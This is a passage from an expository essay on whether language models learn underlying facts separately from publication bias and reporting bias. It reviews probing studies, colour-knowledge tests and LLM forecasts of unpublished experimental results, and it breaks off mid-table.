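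$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

This update applies Bayes' rule one token at a time. Here $\eta$ is the list of state probabilities before the token, and the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai and colleagues trained the transformers only on the tokens. In one experiment the machine had three hidden states, so every belief state corresponds to a point in a triangle, and the points an observer can reach form a fractal. They fitted a linear regression from the network's 64 activations to the correct belief states and recovered the fractal. The fit improved during training and held up on inputs they had left out of the regression, but it broke down when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

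In another experiment, many of the 36 possible belief states implied the same next-token prediction, but the network still kept them apart. Distances between its encodings closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Belief states that imply the same next-token prediction may imply different predictions later, so a network that merged them would predict those later tokens less accurately.

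An optimal predictor has to distinguish two pasts only if they imply different futures. Infinitely many hidden machines can produce the same sequences, and optimal prediction does not require telling them apart.

A literature in which 92% of results are positive can arise with or without publication bias. Either 92% of studies succeed and journals print everything, or 36.5% succeed and journals print only 5% of nulls. Every article is equally likely under both accounts, so no article changes the odds between them, and an optimal predictor can merge them into one hidden state that predicts 92% positives. If the text might continue with a registry, or with a journal that selects results differently, the two accounts imply different continuations and the predictor has to keep them apart. How much training on text rewards this separation therefore depends on how often the same facts reach the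 text through different selection rules.

Belief states concern what a network infers from the text it is given. A model's knowledge of a particular drug, learned from thousands of separate documents, is in its parameters, so the argument about storage is more relevant to that knowledge.

Later work has found belief states in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The models also used these encodings, since replacing one with an unrelated belief state made their predictions much worse. In most cases the activations held enough information for better predictions than the models made. A model's encoding can therefore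 be more accurate than its output, at least on artificial sequences. Whether similar structures arise for the hidden variables of natural language is an open question, according to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### A published result is evidence about both the treatment and the journal

Representing facts and selection fully separately has a drawback, because each published result changes what a reader should think about the treatment and the journal jointly. Suppose a reader gives even odds that a treatment works. Independently, the reader thinks the journal is equally likely to be open, printing every result, or selective, printing all positives and 5% of nulls. As before, a study comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the treatment works and 0.05 if it doesn't. After one published positive, the reader should be 76% confident that the treatment works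 and 64% confident that the journal is selective.

If the reader then learns that the journal prints everything, their belief in the treatment should rise to 94%, and if they learn that it is selective, their belief should fall to 66%. A reader who had stored only the 76% and the 64% could not work out either adjustment.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers encode several hidden processes jointly or separately. They ran five processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, giving the network no indication that there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions. Tracking each process separately would take only 10, and would lose no information as long as each token left the beliefs about the five processes independent. The networks learned the separate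 encoding, with about 11 dimensions accounting for 95% of the variation in their activations.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still began with the 10-dimensional encoding. When there was enough noise, they added more dimensions later in training, which improved their predictions.

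If this carries over to publication bias, a network might first estimate treatments and journals separately and only later encode how they depend on each other. A linear probe could still recover the probability that a treatment works by adding the probability that it works and the journal is selective to the probability that it works and the journal is open. But it would be harder to change the network's estimate of the journal without also changing its estimate of the treatment.

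### How a hidden truth variable can lower the loss

Training may also reward a network for tracking whether a text is reliable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. They checked this in a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked events as true or false. About 2% of the events marked with certainty were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

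To see what this could teach a network, they built training sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. One example is "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". Both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are chosen at random from a long list.

Consider a network that has memorised the correct attributes and is about to predict the second one. If it has worked out from the first pair that the sequence is true, it can predict the second attribute with certainty. If it has worked out that the sequence is false, it can spread its probability over the whole list. A network that ignores the first pair has to hedge. It gives the correct attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time, which costs an extra $-\log_2\rho$ bits on true sequences and $-\log_2(1-\rho)$ bits on false ones. For a very long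 list of attributes, the average extra cost is

$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is the binary entropy of the truth rate. It peaks at one bit when half the sequences are true. At $\rho=0.99$ it is only 0.08 bits, because a network that treats every sequence as true is rarely wrong.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer at a truth rate of $\rho=0.99$ and saw two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the network memorised the correct attributes and predicted them even in false sequences. A linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network stopped predicting a correct second attribute after an incorrect first one. A truth rate of 0.999 delayed the linear separation further, and when every sequence was true, it never appeared in these fully trained networks.

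The network detects falsehood by comparing the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. When the two match, parts of their encodings cancel, and a later normalisation step turns the smaller total into a more confident prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers trained on simple factual sentences, but they regard this mechanism as only one way a truth encoding could arise.

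A similar calculation applies to selection rules. Suppose half the articles about the treatment that succeeds 30% of the time come from journals that print everything, and half from journals that print every positive result but only 5% of nulls. Positives make up 30% of the results in the first group and 90% in the second. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of journal needs about 0.29 fewer bits per result than one that doesn't, so training clearly rewards representing selectivity as a hidden property of the source.

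But "truth" in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. In a selective record, the most common answer may be wrong. If most articles report that a useless drug works, a network trained this way might encode the claim as true and treat the occasional null result as a sign that the text is unreliable. A reader who allowed for publication bias would give that null result extra weight.

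### When errors follow a pattern

The false attributes in the four-token experiment were random. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with errors that follow a rule. His main training corpora contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each worked out once correctly and once incorrectly, so frequency could not lead the model to prefer either kind of answer.

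A common way to test for a preference is to check whether a model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this test is misleading. If there are ten possible errors, a model that merely copies the frequencies in its training data gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error, and it wins every comparison. He instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability given to all the answers his generator could have produced:

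$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Size of model (parameters) | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 86 million | 59.0% |
| By one consistent false rule | 3.5 to 86 million | 43.5–48.8% |
| At random | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5–56.8% |
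| By one consistent false rule | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 49.3–50.7% |
| By a digit visible in the problem | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer had a modest advantage over random errors and none over a consistent false rule. In the smaller models, the shares for the consistent rule were below 50% mainly because the false answers were slightly shorter, and shorter strings are more probable. When Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

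In the last condition, a digit in the problem determined which of several errors the corpus contained, so a model could learn to predict the error. This pushed the correct answer's share below half. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models shifted towards the false answers or became less sure of the correct one. The correct answer was still more likely than the specific error determined by the digit. A model of 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 65% of the two answers' combined probability.

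Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from an earlier version of the work: that models prefer truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe, that consistent errors drive the correct answer below chance, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The first claim relied on an experiment in which replacing one false rule with two raised the score on the misleading test from 47% to 79%. On the new measure, the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

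The remaining results have limits too. In the main corpora, models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for the correct answer, partly because small models assign too much probability to answers that never occur. One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, did lose to the correct answer. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. The clean measurements all come from mathematics, and he makes no claims about commercial models.

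Publication bias resembles the patterned errors more than the random ones, since it pushes the record in a consistent direction. It also makes the misleading answer more common. When Krestnikov made a consistent false rule more common than the truth, by 60 to 40, models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 this rose to 90%. This condition has only one false answer, so the flaw in the paired test doesn't affect these figures. They suggest that a model won't discount a misleading result simply because it is wrong, and that some other pattern in the text has to set the facts apart.

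### Learning from what people leave out

Krestnikov put false statements into the training data, as did Ravfogel and colleagues, whereas publication bias mostly takes true ones out. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, come closer to this problem. They imagine speakers who aim to be informative and brief, and so tend to leave out anything their earlier sentences imply. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" will rarely add "I have a cat".

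The gaps in what such speakers say carry information about what their sentences mean. Merrill and colleagues prove that sentence $x$ implies sentence $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

Here $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$, and the dollar sign marks the end of a text. Roughly, the equation holds when $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it would be after itself. A perfect predictor of these speakers' text would contain enough information to recover the implications they left unsaid. In a test on artificial text, simple models that predict each word from the last few yielded some of this information.

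The method depends on knowing the speakers' rule for leaving things out. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied a version of the test to real language models and found that, on broad collections of sentences, it worked better than chance only with its sign reversed. Sentences that followed logically from the previous ones were more likely to appear, because people repeat and explain themselves far more than the theory assumes. In samples of books, news and other web text, at least about one sentence in a thousand was redundant in this sense, whereas the researchers estimated that the theory's ideal speakers would produce fewer than one in 100,000. The models had learned something about implication, but anyone using the original rule would have drawn the opposite conclusions from their predictions. A researcher who assumed the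 wrong degree of publication bias could make the same mistake when trying to extract facts from a model's predictions.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on documents from which a known rule has removed some results, and then looked for the facts and the rule inside the model. An experimenter could build one without much difficulty by inventing several thousand treatments, giving each a true success rate, and simulating studies of them. Fifty invented journals would report the studies accurately, printing every positive result but omitting between 0% and 95% of null results, depending on the journal.

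The experimenter should assign treatments to journals at random. If effective treatments tended to appear in selective journals, a model could mistake one property for the other. Each treatment should also have the same number of published articles, so that a model can't infer from that number how often the treatment succeeds. The experimenter could arrange this by simulating studies until each journal had filled its quota.

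Comparing several training corpora would show which conditions lead to separation:

| Training corpus | What the documents determine |
|---|---|
| One journal, positive or null results only | Published shares, but not the facts or the rule |
| Many journals with different rules | Differences between treatments and between journals, but not the overall level of success |
| Many journals, including one that prints everything | The facts and the rules |
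| One journal, with effect sizes and standard errors | The facts and the relative selection rule, under Andrews and Kasy's assumptions |

A model trained on the first corpus should show no sign of separation. If probes appeared to find the true success rates there, the probes or the design would be flawed. The fourth corpus would test whether a model uses statistical clues to selection when it could instead memorise the published distribution.

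*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) offers a method for studying more realistic documents. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions, following a hidden schedule. He then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text. Because he knew the schedule, he could calculate what an ideal observer would believe at every token and compare this with what probes found in the new model. The best probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

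The probes had an R² of 0.49 against the ideal observer's beliefs. They still reached 0.41 in one of his controls, a model trained on the same eight directions but with a schedule that jumped between them at random. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the directions, and little from learning the schedule. In the omission experiment, a matching control would be a model trained on articles with shuffled journal names, so that a journal's name gave no information about its selection rule.

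The experimenter would train one probe to read each treatment's true success rate and another to read each journal's selection rule. The test treatments should have true and published success rates that differ widely, since a probe could otherwise succeed by reading the published rate. The experimenter would also need to run the same probes on an untrained network, because probes can score well even there. In one setup in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of networks that track interacting agents, linear probes reached an R² of at least 0.83 before the network was trained.

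Probes can find information that a model never uses, so the next step would be to alter the model's encoding of one journal's selection rule. If the model represents that rule separately from the facts about treatments, its predictions for that journal should change, while its predictions for the same treatments elsewhere stay the same.

Another version could leave a trace of each unpublished study, such as a gap in a series of registration numbers. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at identifying the parts removed from a document, but did much better when placeholders marked the gaps. The experimenter could also remove the journals' names, to see whether the model relies on them as source tags or can recognise a selective journal from its articles alone.

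The decisive test would use a new journal that publishes every result. The model would first read enough of its articles about familiar treatments to reveal this policy, and then predict the journal's results for two other kinds of treatment. Both kinds would have 90% positive results in the training data. The first would have appeared only in a journal that drops 95% of null results, so its true success rate would be about 30%. The second would have appeared only in a journal that publishes everything, so its true success rate would be 90%. A model that had stored the published shares would predict 90% for both, and one that had learned to discount all positive results would lower both predictions by the same amount. Only a model that had stored the facts separately from each journal's selection rule would predict about 30% for the first and 90% for the second.

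## Do language models correct for what ordinary writing leaves out?

Everyday facts make an easier test than drug trials, because anyone can check the answer. Most bananas are yellow, yet *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found "green banana" more than four times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Writers seldom mention a colour that their readers will assume. A text predictor has to reproduce that habit, but it might also learn what colour bananas usually are.

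### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" only 725,034 times. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the mismatch to people leaving out what their readers already know and writing about what interests them.

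The formula for a selective record also applies here if we replace a journal's decision to publish a result with a writer's decision to mention something. If nine in ten of the bananas writers see are yellow, writers must be about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as that of a yellow one to produce the counts in Google's books. As with counts of positive and null results, though, we can't infer the selection rule from these phrase counts alone.

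Gordon and Van Durme point to several kinds of indirect evidence of what writers leave out. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break. "The tree had no branches" would hardly be worth saying unless trees usually had branches.

How often writers omit a detail is also a clue. Paik and colleagues found a colour word before about 6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour and 20% of mentions of objects such as cars and shirts, which can be any colour. If writers rarely give an object's colour, it probably has a usual one, although the omission doesn't show which colour that is.

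### Small models followed the text, and larger ones moved away from it

Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 familiar objects appears in each of 11 colours. They compared the ratings with phrase counts from books and with the predictions of 14 text-trained models, such as versions of GPT-2, for sentences like "Most bananas are". The models' predictions were closer to the phrase counts than to the human ratings. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.63 against the phrase counts and between 0.40 and 0.43 against the ratings.

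Reporting bias should do the most harm for the 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots and spinach. The best model named the right colour for 43% of them, while choosing the most common phrase in the books gave the right colour for 44%. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits what models can learn from text alone.

Tests of larger models soon weakened that conclusion. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested the same objects on models that included GPT-3 and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They gave each model five examples of objects with their colours and then asked about a new object. For objects with a single typical colour, the largest GPT-3 model was right 82% of the time and the largest PaLM model 81%.

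The results for GPT-3 on all 521 objects show how the pattern changed with size (the parameter counts are outside estimates):

| Parameters | Right colour | Agreement with people | Agreement with phrase counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1.3 billion | 28.8% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 6.7 billion | 42.4% | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 175 billion | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

As the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, they agreed more with both people and phrase counts. The largest model agreed much more with people but no more with the counts, so better memory for short phrases can't explain its improvement. Liu and colleagues concluded that very large text models can overcome some reporting bias of the kind found in how often words appear near each other.

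The prompt also made a large difference. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM model was right about only 53% of the single-colour objects. Examples about other objects could hardly have taught it the colour of a carrot, so it probably already had much of this information but did not produce it without the examples.

Newer text models do well at a much smaller size. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, tested two models with 7 billion parameters on the same objects. The models' colour rankings correlated with the human ratings at 0.47 to 0.57, depending on the model and how it was asked. RoBERTa, one of the models from the 2021 study, scored 0.24 under the same conditions.

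Cui and colleagues also used what people leave out. They measured how much a model's encoding of "There is a penguin" changed when they added a colour to the sentence. "Black" should change the meaning very little, since a reader already assumes it, while "green" should change it a lot. This method raised the best correlation to 0.59 with text models that had extra training in comparing sentences.

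### What images add

A photograph shows a banana's colour whether or not anyone would bother to mention it. Images therefore give a model a second record of the world, which leaves out different things than text does. In the 2021 study, Paik and colleagues trained small networks to read colours from the encodings of several models. The colours read from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, had an agreement of 0.64 with the human ratings, compared with about 0.55 for the best text model. Cui and colleagues found a narrower gap, with 0.63 for the best image-trained model and 0.59 for the best text model, although the text model was about ten times as large.

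Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested whether image models encode an object's usual colour even when the image doesn't show it. They gave the models greyscale photographs and trained probes to identify the colour. For DINOv2, a family of models trained on images without captions, the probes were right 42% to 52% of the time on kinds of object they hadn't been trained on, depending on the model's size and how thoroughly the researchers removed brightness cues. Always guessing the most common colour would have been right 14% of the time. The probes also worked on photographs whose objects had been the wrong colour before conversion to grey, so they weren't simply relying on traces of the original colour.

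A model can score better after training on images even if its training text already contained the relevant facts. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared text models with versions that had also trained on images. The image-trained versions often did better on written questions about which things belong to which categories, but their underlying knowledge of the categories was much the same, and image training had mainly helped them use it.

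Image captions also have a reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that people describing a picture rarely say where things are, how many there are, what is missing or what happens next. They estimate that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of two billion captioned web images, describe spatial relations. Training larger models on more of these captions helped somewhat with counting but hardly at all with spatial relations or negation, because the additional captions left out the same things.

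Asking people for the missing information worked better. When Kamath and colleagues gave annotators standard instructions, 2 captions in 100 contained a relevant negation, compared with 52 in 100 when the instructions asked for negation. Several commercial models scored above 90% on the spatial test, but their developers haven't published enough about the training data to explain why.

According to Kamath and colleagues, colour is an easier case because a model can learn it from one object and apply it to another. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam. The colour results may therefore be weak evidence of how models handle facts they can't infer from common examples.

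A model can also rely too much on what is typical. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested models on images that defy common sense, and most scored only around 30% on questions about objects' colours. Learned associations between objects and their usual colours may have caused errors, though the models may also have attached colours to the wrong objects.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

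Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, looked for a similar distortion in what models learn about events. They gave five text models pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order. The models gave the plausible sentence the higher probability 96% of the time on average when the other sentence described an impossible event, as in "The laptop bought the teacher". This fell to 78% when the other event was just unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", compared with 95% for people.

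Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias explains part of this gap. People write about unlikely events because they are unusual, but impossible events hardly appear in text. The study didn't count events in the training data to check this. Kauf and colleagues also discuss whether the gap may arise because the impossible sentences break a simple rule about verbs, such as that a buyer must be alive. A model could learn that rule without knowing how often anything happens.

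A later study, *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025), replicated the gap on 35 models, then made the test harder by comparing impossible events that fitted the topic with possible events that didn't. In one pair, a car got a parking ticket from either "the brake" or "the explorer". Every model tested on these pairs gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least about half the time. In a separate series of ten models with up to 12 billion parameters, none did better than chance at any point in training. Michaelov and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on how closely words are related, rather than on knowledge of what can happen.

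However, the probability of a sentence is a poor measure of what a model encodes about an event, because a text predictor should give higher probabilities to common words and to words that fit the topic regardless. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at activations instead. They averaged the difference between a model's activations for, say, probable and impossible events, and used the resulting direction to classify new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified sentences as well as sentence probabilities did or better, sometimes by a wide margin. This also held for pairs with the same trap, taken from the collection that supplied Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences. Models can therefore encode a distinction that their sentence probabilities obscure. Lepori and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the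 directions also influence what the models write.

### Inferring a colour or reading it

A language model could have learned that bananas are yellow in two ways. It might have inferred this from indirect clues, such as remarks about waiting for green bananas to ripen, which would be a correction for reporting bias. Or its training data might have included a children's book with the sentence "bananas are yellow", in which case no correction was needed.

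Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle this. They counted phrases of two or three words, which would miss a colour given elsewhere in the passage. Their questions also contained the word "most". Sentences that begin with "most bananas" usually describe the typical banana, so a model could answer from those sentences alone, without correcting for the misleading phrases. Paik and colleagues' ratings have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on the answers.

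None of these colour studies removed explicit statements from the training text. A researcher could choose half the objects, delete every passage that states their usual colours, and keep the passages that only hint at them. If a model trained on this text still named those colours correctly, it would have inferred them. The task may be hard even for people. Kauf and colleagues cite research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours matched the inadequate colour information in what sighted people say.

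### Why unpublished studies leave fewer clues

Everyone knows that bananas are yellow, so people don't mention it, but that shared knowledge affects much else that they write. Hardly anyone outside the research team knows about an unpublished null result, so other authors can't presuppose it. In the TESS archive, 38 of the 48 experiments with null results remained unpublished, and little in the published literature would read differently if those 38 had found an effect.

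Expressions of surprise help with everyday facts but can mislead about research findings. Someone who is surprised that a dropped glass didn't break is drawing on experience with glasses. A researcher who writes that a drug "surprisingly" had no effect may be drawing on the published literature, so the remark could reinforce that literature's bias instead of correcting it.

Some indirect evidence of unpublished studies exists, such as a cluster of results just past the threshold for significance or a registered trial with no published report. But while the clue in "Both my legs hurt" is in the sentence itself, a reader can see such a cluster only by comparing numbers from many papers. Even then, the cluster indicates how selective the field is, but not which treatments failed in the missing studies.

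## Do language models foresee results that were never published or did not replicate?

Ego depletion is the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. As Chauhan recounts, many early experiments supported it, but in 2016 a large study across several laboratories found little sign of it. A language model that doubts ego depletion today may simply have been trained on accounts of that study. It may also have learned from essays on publication bias that many findings in psychology fail to replicate. It could not use either kind of doubt to identify which other findings are wrong if nobody has reported their failure.

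A telling test therefore asks which particular findings will fail, and it uses results that the model's training data did not contain.

### General scepticism and knowledge of particular findings

Suppose a literature contains 100 findings, and 36 of them would replicate, which is the rate Chauhan gives for psychology. Four imaginary forecasters each give every finding a probability of replicating.

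| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Average | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the literature at face value | 92% for every finding | 92% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Doubts everything equally | 36% for every finding | 36% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Can tell findings apart, but is too optimistic | 98% for half, 86% for the other half | 92% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Can tell findings apart, at the right level | 60% for half, 12% for the other half | 36% | 0.17 | 0.76 |

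In the last two rows, 30 of the 50 findings with the higher probability replicate, as do 6 of the other 50. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting a replication as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen finding that replicates above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

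Doubting every finding equally cuts the Brier score by more than half and requires no knowledge of any particular finding. A model could learn to do this from a few essays on the replication crisis. The optimistic forecaster in the third row ranks findings as well as the one in the fourth row but expects 92% of them to replicate. A forecaster can therefore have a high AUROC, or a high correlation between its forecasts and the results, and still be badly biased.

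### Survey experiments that GPT-4 could not have read about

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, built an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They gave GPT-4 the material for each experimental condition and had it answer the survey as a representative sample of Americans might. They took the difference between its answers in two conditions as the predicted effect.

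These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. The 2026 paper also found that correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff.

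Recall of published results therefore can't explain the accuracy. But "unpublished" here means only that the results were not yet public on a certain date, not that the researchers had abandoned a null result. Some of these studies may have come out later.

The archive contains many null results. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) reports a reanalysis of 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had predicted an effect. In 93 of them, or 60%, the human participants showed no significant effect. In a literature where 92% of results are positive, that share would be about 8%, so this archive is a better test of unbiased belief than a sample of journal articles.

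GPT-4 ranked the effects well but systematically overestimated their size. Its squared errors were only 10% smaller than those of a forecaster who always predicts no effect. When Shao and colleagues multiplied its predictions by a common factor, estimated from the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%.

A rough calculation shows how large the exaggeration was. Let $r$ be the correlation between predicted and real effects, measured around zero, and let $k$ be the typical size of the predictions divided by the typical size of the real effects. The proportional reduction in squared error is then

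$$\text{improvement}=2kr-k^2$$

Shao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81. With that correlation, an improvement of 0.10 implies that $k$ is about 1.56, so GPT-4's predicted effects were typically about one and a half times the size of the real ones. The formula gives its best value, 0.81² or about 0.66, when $k$ equals $r$. Roughly halving every prediction would achieve this. GPT-4 was therefore much like the optimistic forecaster in the third row of the table.

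GPT-4 was less clearly able to predict null results. Always predicting a null result would correctly classify the human results as significant or not in 93 of the 156 comparisons. GPT-4 did so in 91 or 110, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in its predictions.

They also counted how often GPT-4's prediction was demonstrably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. It passed this test 58 times, but a prediction of zero would also have passed in 42 of those cases. A simulation with the same amount of noise and no response to the treatment would have passed about 61 times. Where a prediction of zero failed, however, GPT-4 passed 16 times, while the simulation would have passed fewer than two times. Most of the evidence that GPT-4 had information about particular experiments therefore comes from experiments with real effects.

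Simulations do not always exaggerate effects. Shao and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, simulate two experiments that told people how many others supported action on climate change. The results ruled out an average overestimate of more than 0.08 standard deviations in the effects on people's intentions. The simulated participants' beliefs about other people's views moved by only 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real participants. However, Sonnet recognised one of the two experiments in all 20 attempts, so it may have relied on more than the materials.

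### Economics results released after training

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the results directly rather than simulate participants. The main sample contains 1,459 effects from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its training cutoff and gave the models no web access.

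The most recent model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Some of the plans described pilot results that could have revealed the answer. Without those papers, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for predicting zero.

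Vivalt also asked the models to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none from the papers in the sample, but flagged some from papers Vivalt had excluded because their findings had become public earlier. If the test had used older studies, remembered results could easily have been counted as predictions.

A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the reported results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. Its forecasts needed only slight shrinking, whereas GPT-4's simulated effects needed halving. The two tests also differed in methods and subject matter, so better models may not account for all of the improvement. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of results fell inside ranges that should have contained 80% of them.

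These figures are strong evidence that current models contain some information about particular interventions, but weaker evidence about null results. Vivalt's main results do not separate null effects from the rest, and squared error gives most weight to large effects. A few papers with large errors account for much of the total squared error.

The sample is also selective, because a forecast could count only if the researchers had written a paper and reported that outcome in it. Vivalt used AI models to turn the research plans into 14,103 questions, but could match only 5,307 of them to a result in the papers. Many of the missing results may never have existed, because the questions covered subgroups and time periods that the researchers might not have analysed. The researchers may have found others and left them out.

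In the TESS experiments, the rate of null results was 22% overall but 9% in the published articles. A forecaster who gave every experiment the correct 22% chance of a null result would therefore look too pessimistic to anyone who checked only those articles. Testing forecasts on reported results can reward the bias that the test is meant to detect.

Economics may have less of this bias than other fields. Vivalt notes that randomised trials may limit selective reporting, and many papers in the sample were working papers that had not yet been published in a journal. A researcher could test this by asking the study teams for a random sample of the unmatched results and checking whether the models overestimated those, on average, by more than they underestimated the reported ones.

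### Simulated effects where people showed none

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) replaced the participants in 156 randomly selected psychology and management studies with language models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations.

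If a single model had both rates, it would be about as likely to produce a significant effect whether or not people showed one, so its result would not help predict theirs. Each rate is the highest for any model tested, so the two may come from different models, and some of the human null results may have come from samples too small to detect a real effect. Even so, a researcher who used such a simulation to decide which ideas to drop would drop very few.

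A model that has learned from journal articles that experiments usually work might well simulate participants who respond as the experimenters predicted. However, the simulation method can produce the same pattern without any publication bias. The usual measure of effect size divides the difference between two groups' means by the standard deviation within the groups. If simulated participants vary half as much as real ones, the same difference in means gives twice the effect size and reaches significance more easily.

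When a model's answers vary less, the same difference between groups is a larger effect in standard deviations. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 simulated effects were larger than 4 standard deviations and one reached 21.6, while no effect in the original human experiments exceeded 2. Overestimated effects are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to be overoptimistic from the literature, unless researchers rule out low variation as the cause.

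Saynova and colleagues tested whether simulations could identify findings that don't replicate. They took 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known experiments with large samples of people. Nine of the 14 had replicated. Four models each generated 1,000 sets of answers per condition, and a significant simulated effect in the original direction counted as a prediction that the study would replicate.

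They scored the predictions with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of predicted replications that really happened, and recall is the share of real replications that the model predicted. The headline score was 77%, from Mistral 7B, a small open model. It produced usable answers for 11 studies, and its precision and recall imply these results:

| | Replicated in people | Did not replicate in people |
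|---|---|---|
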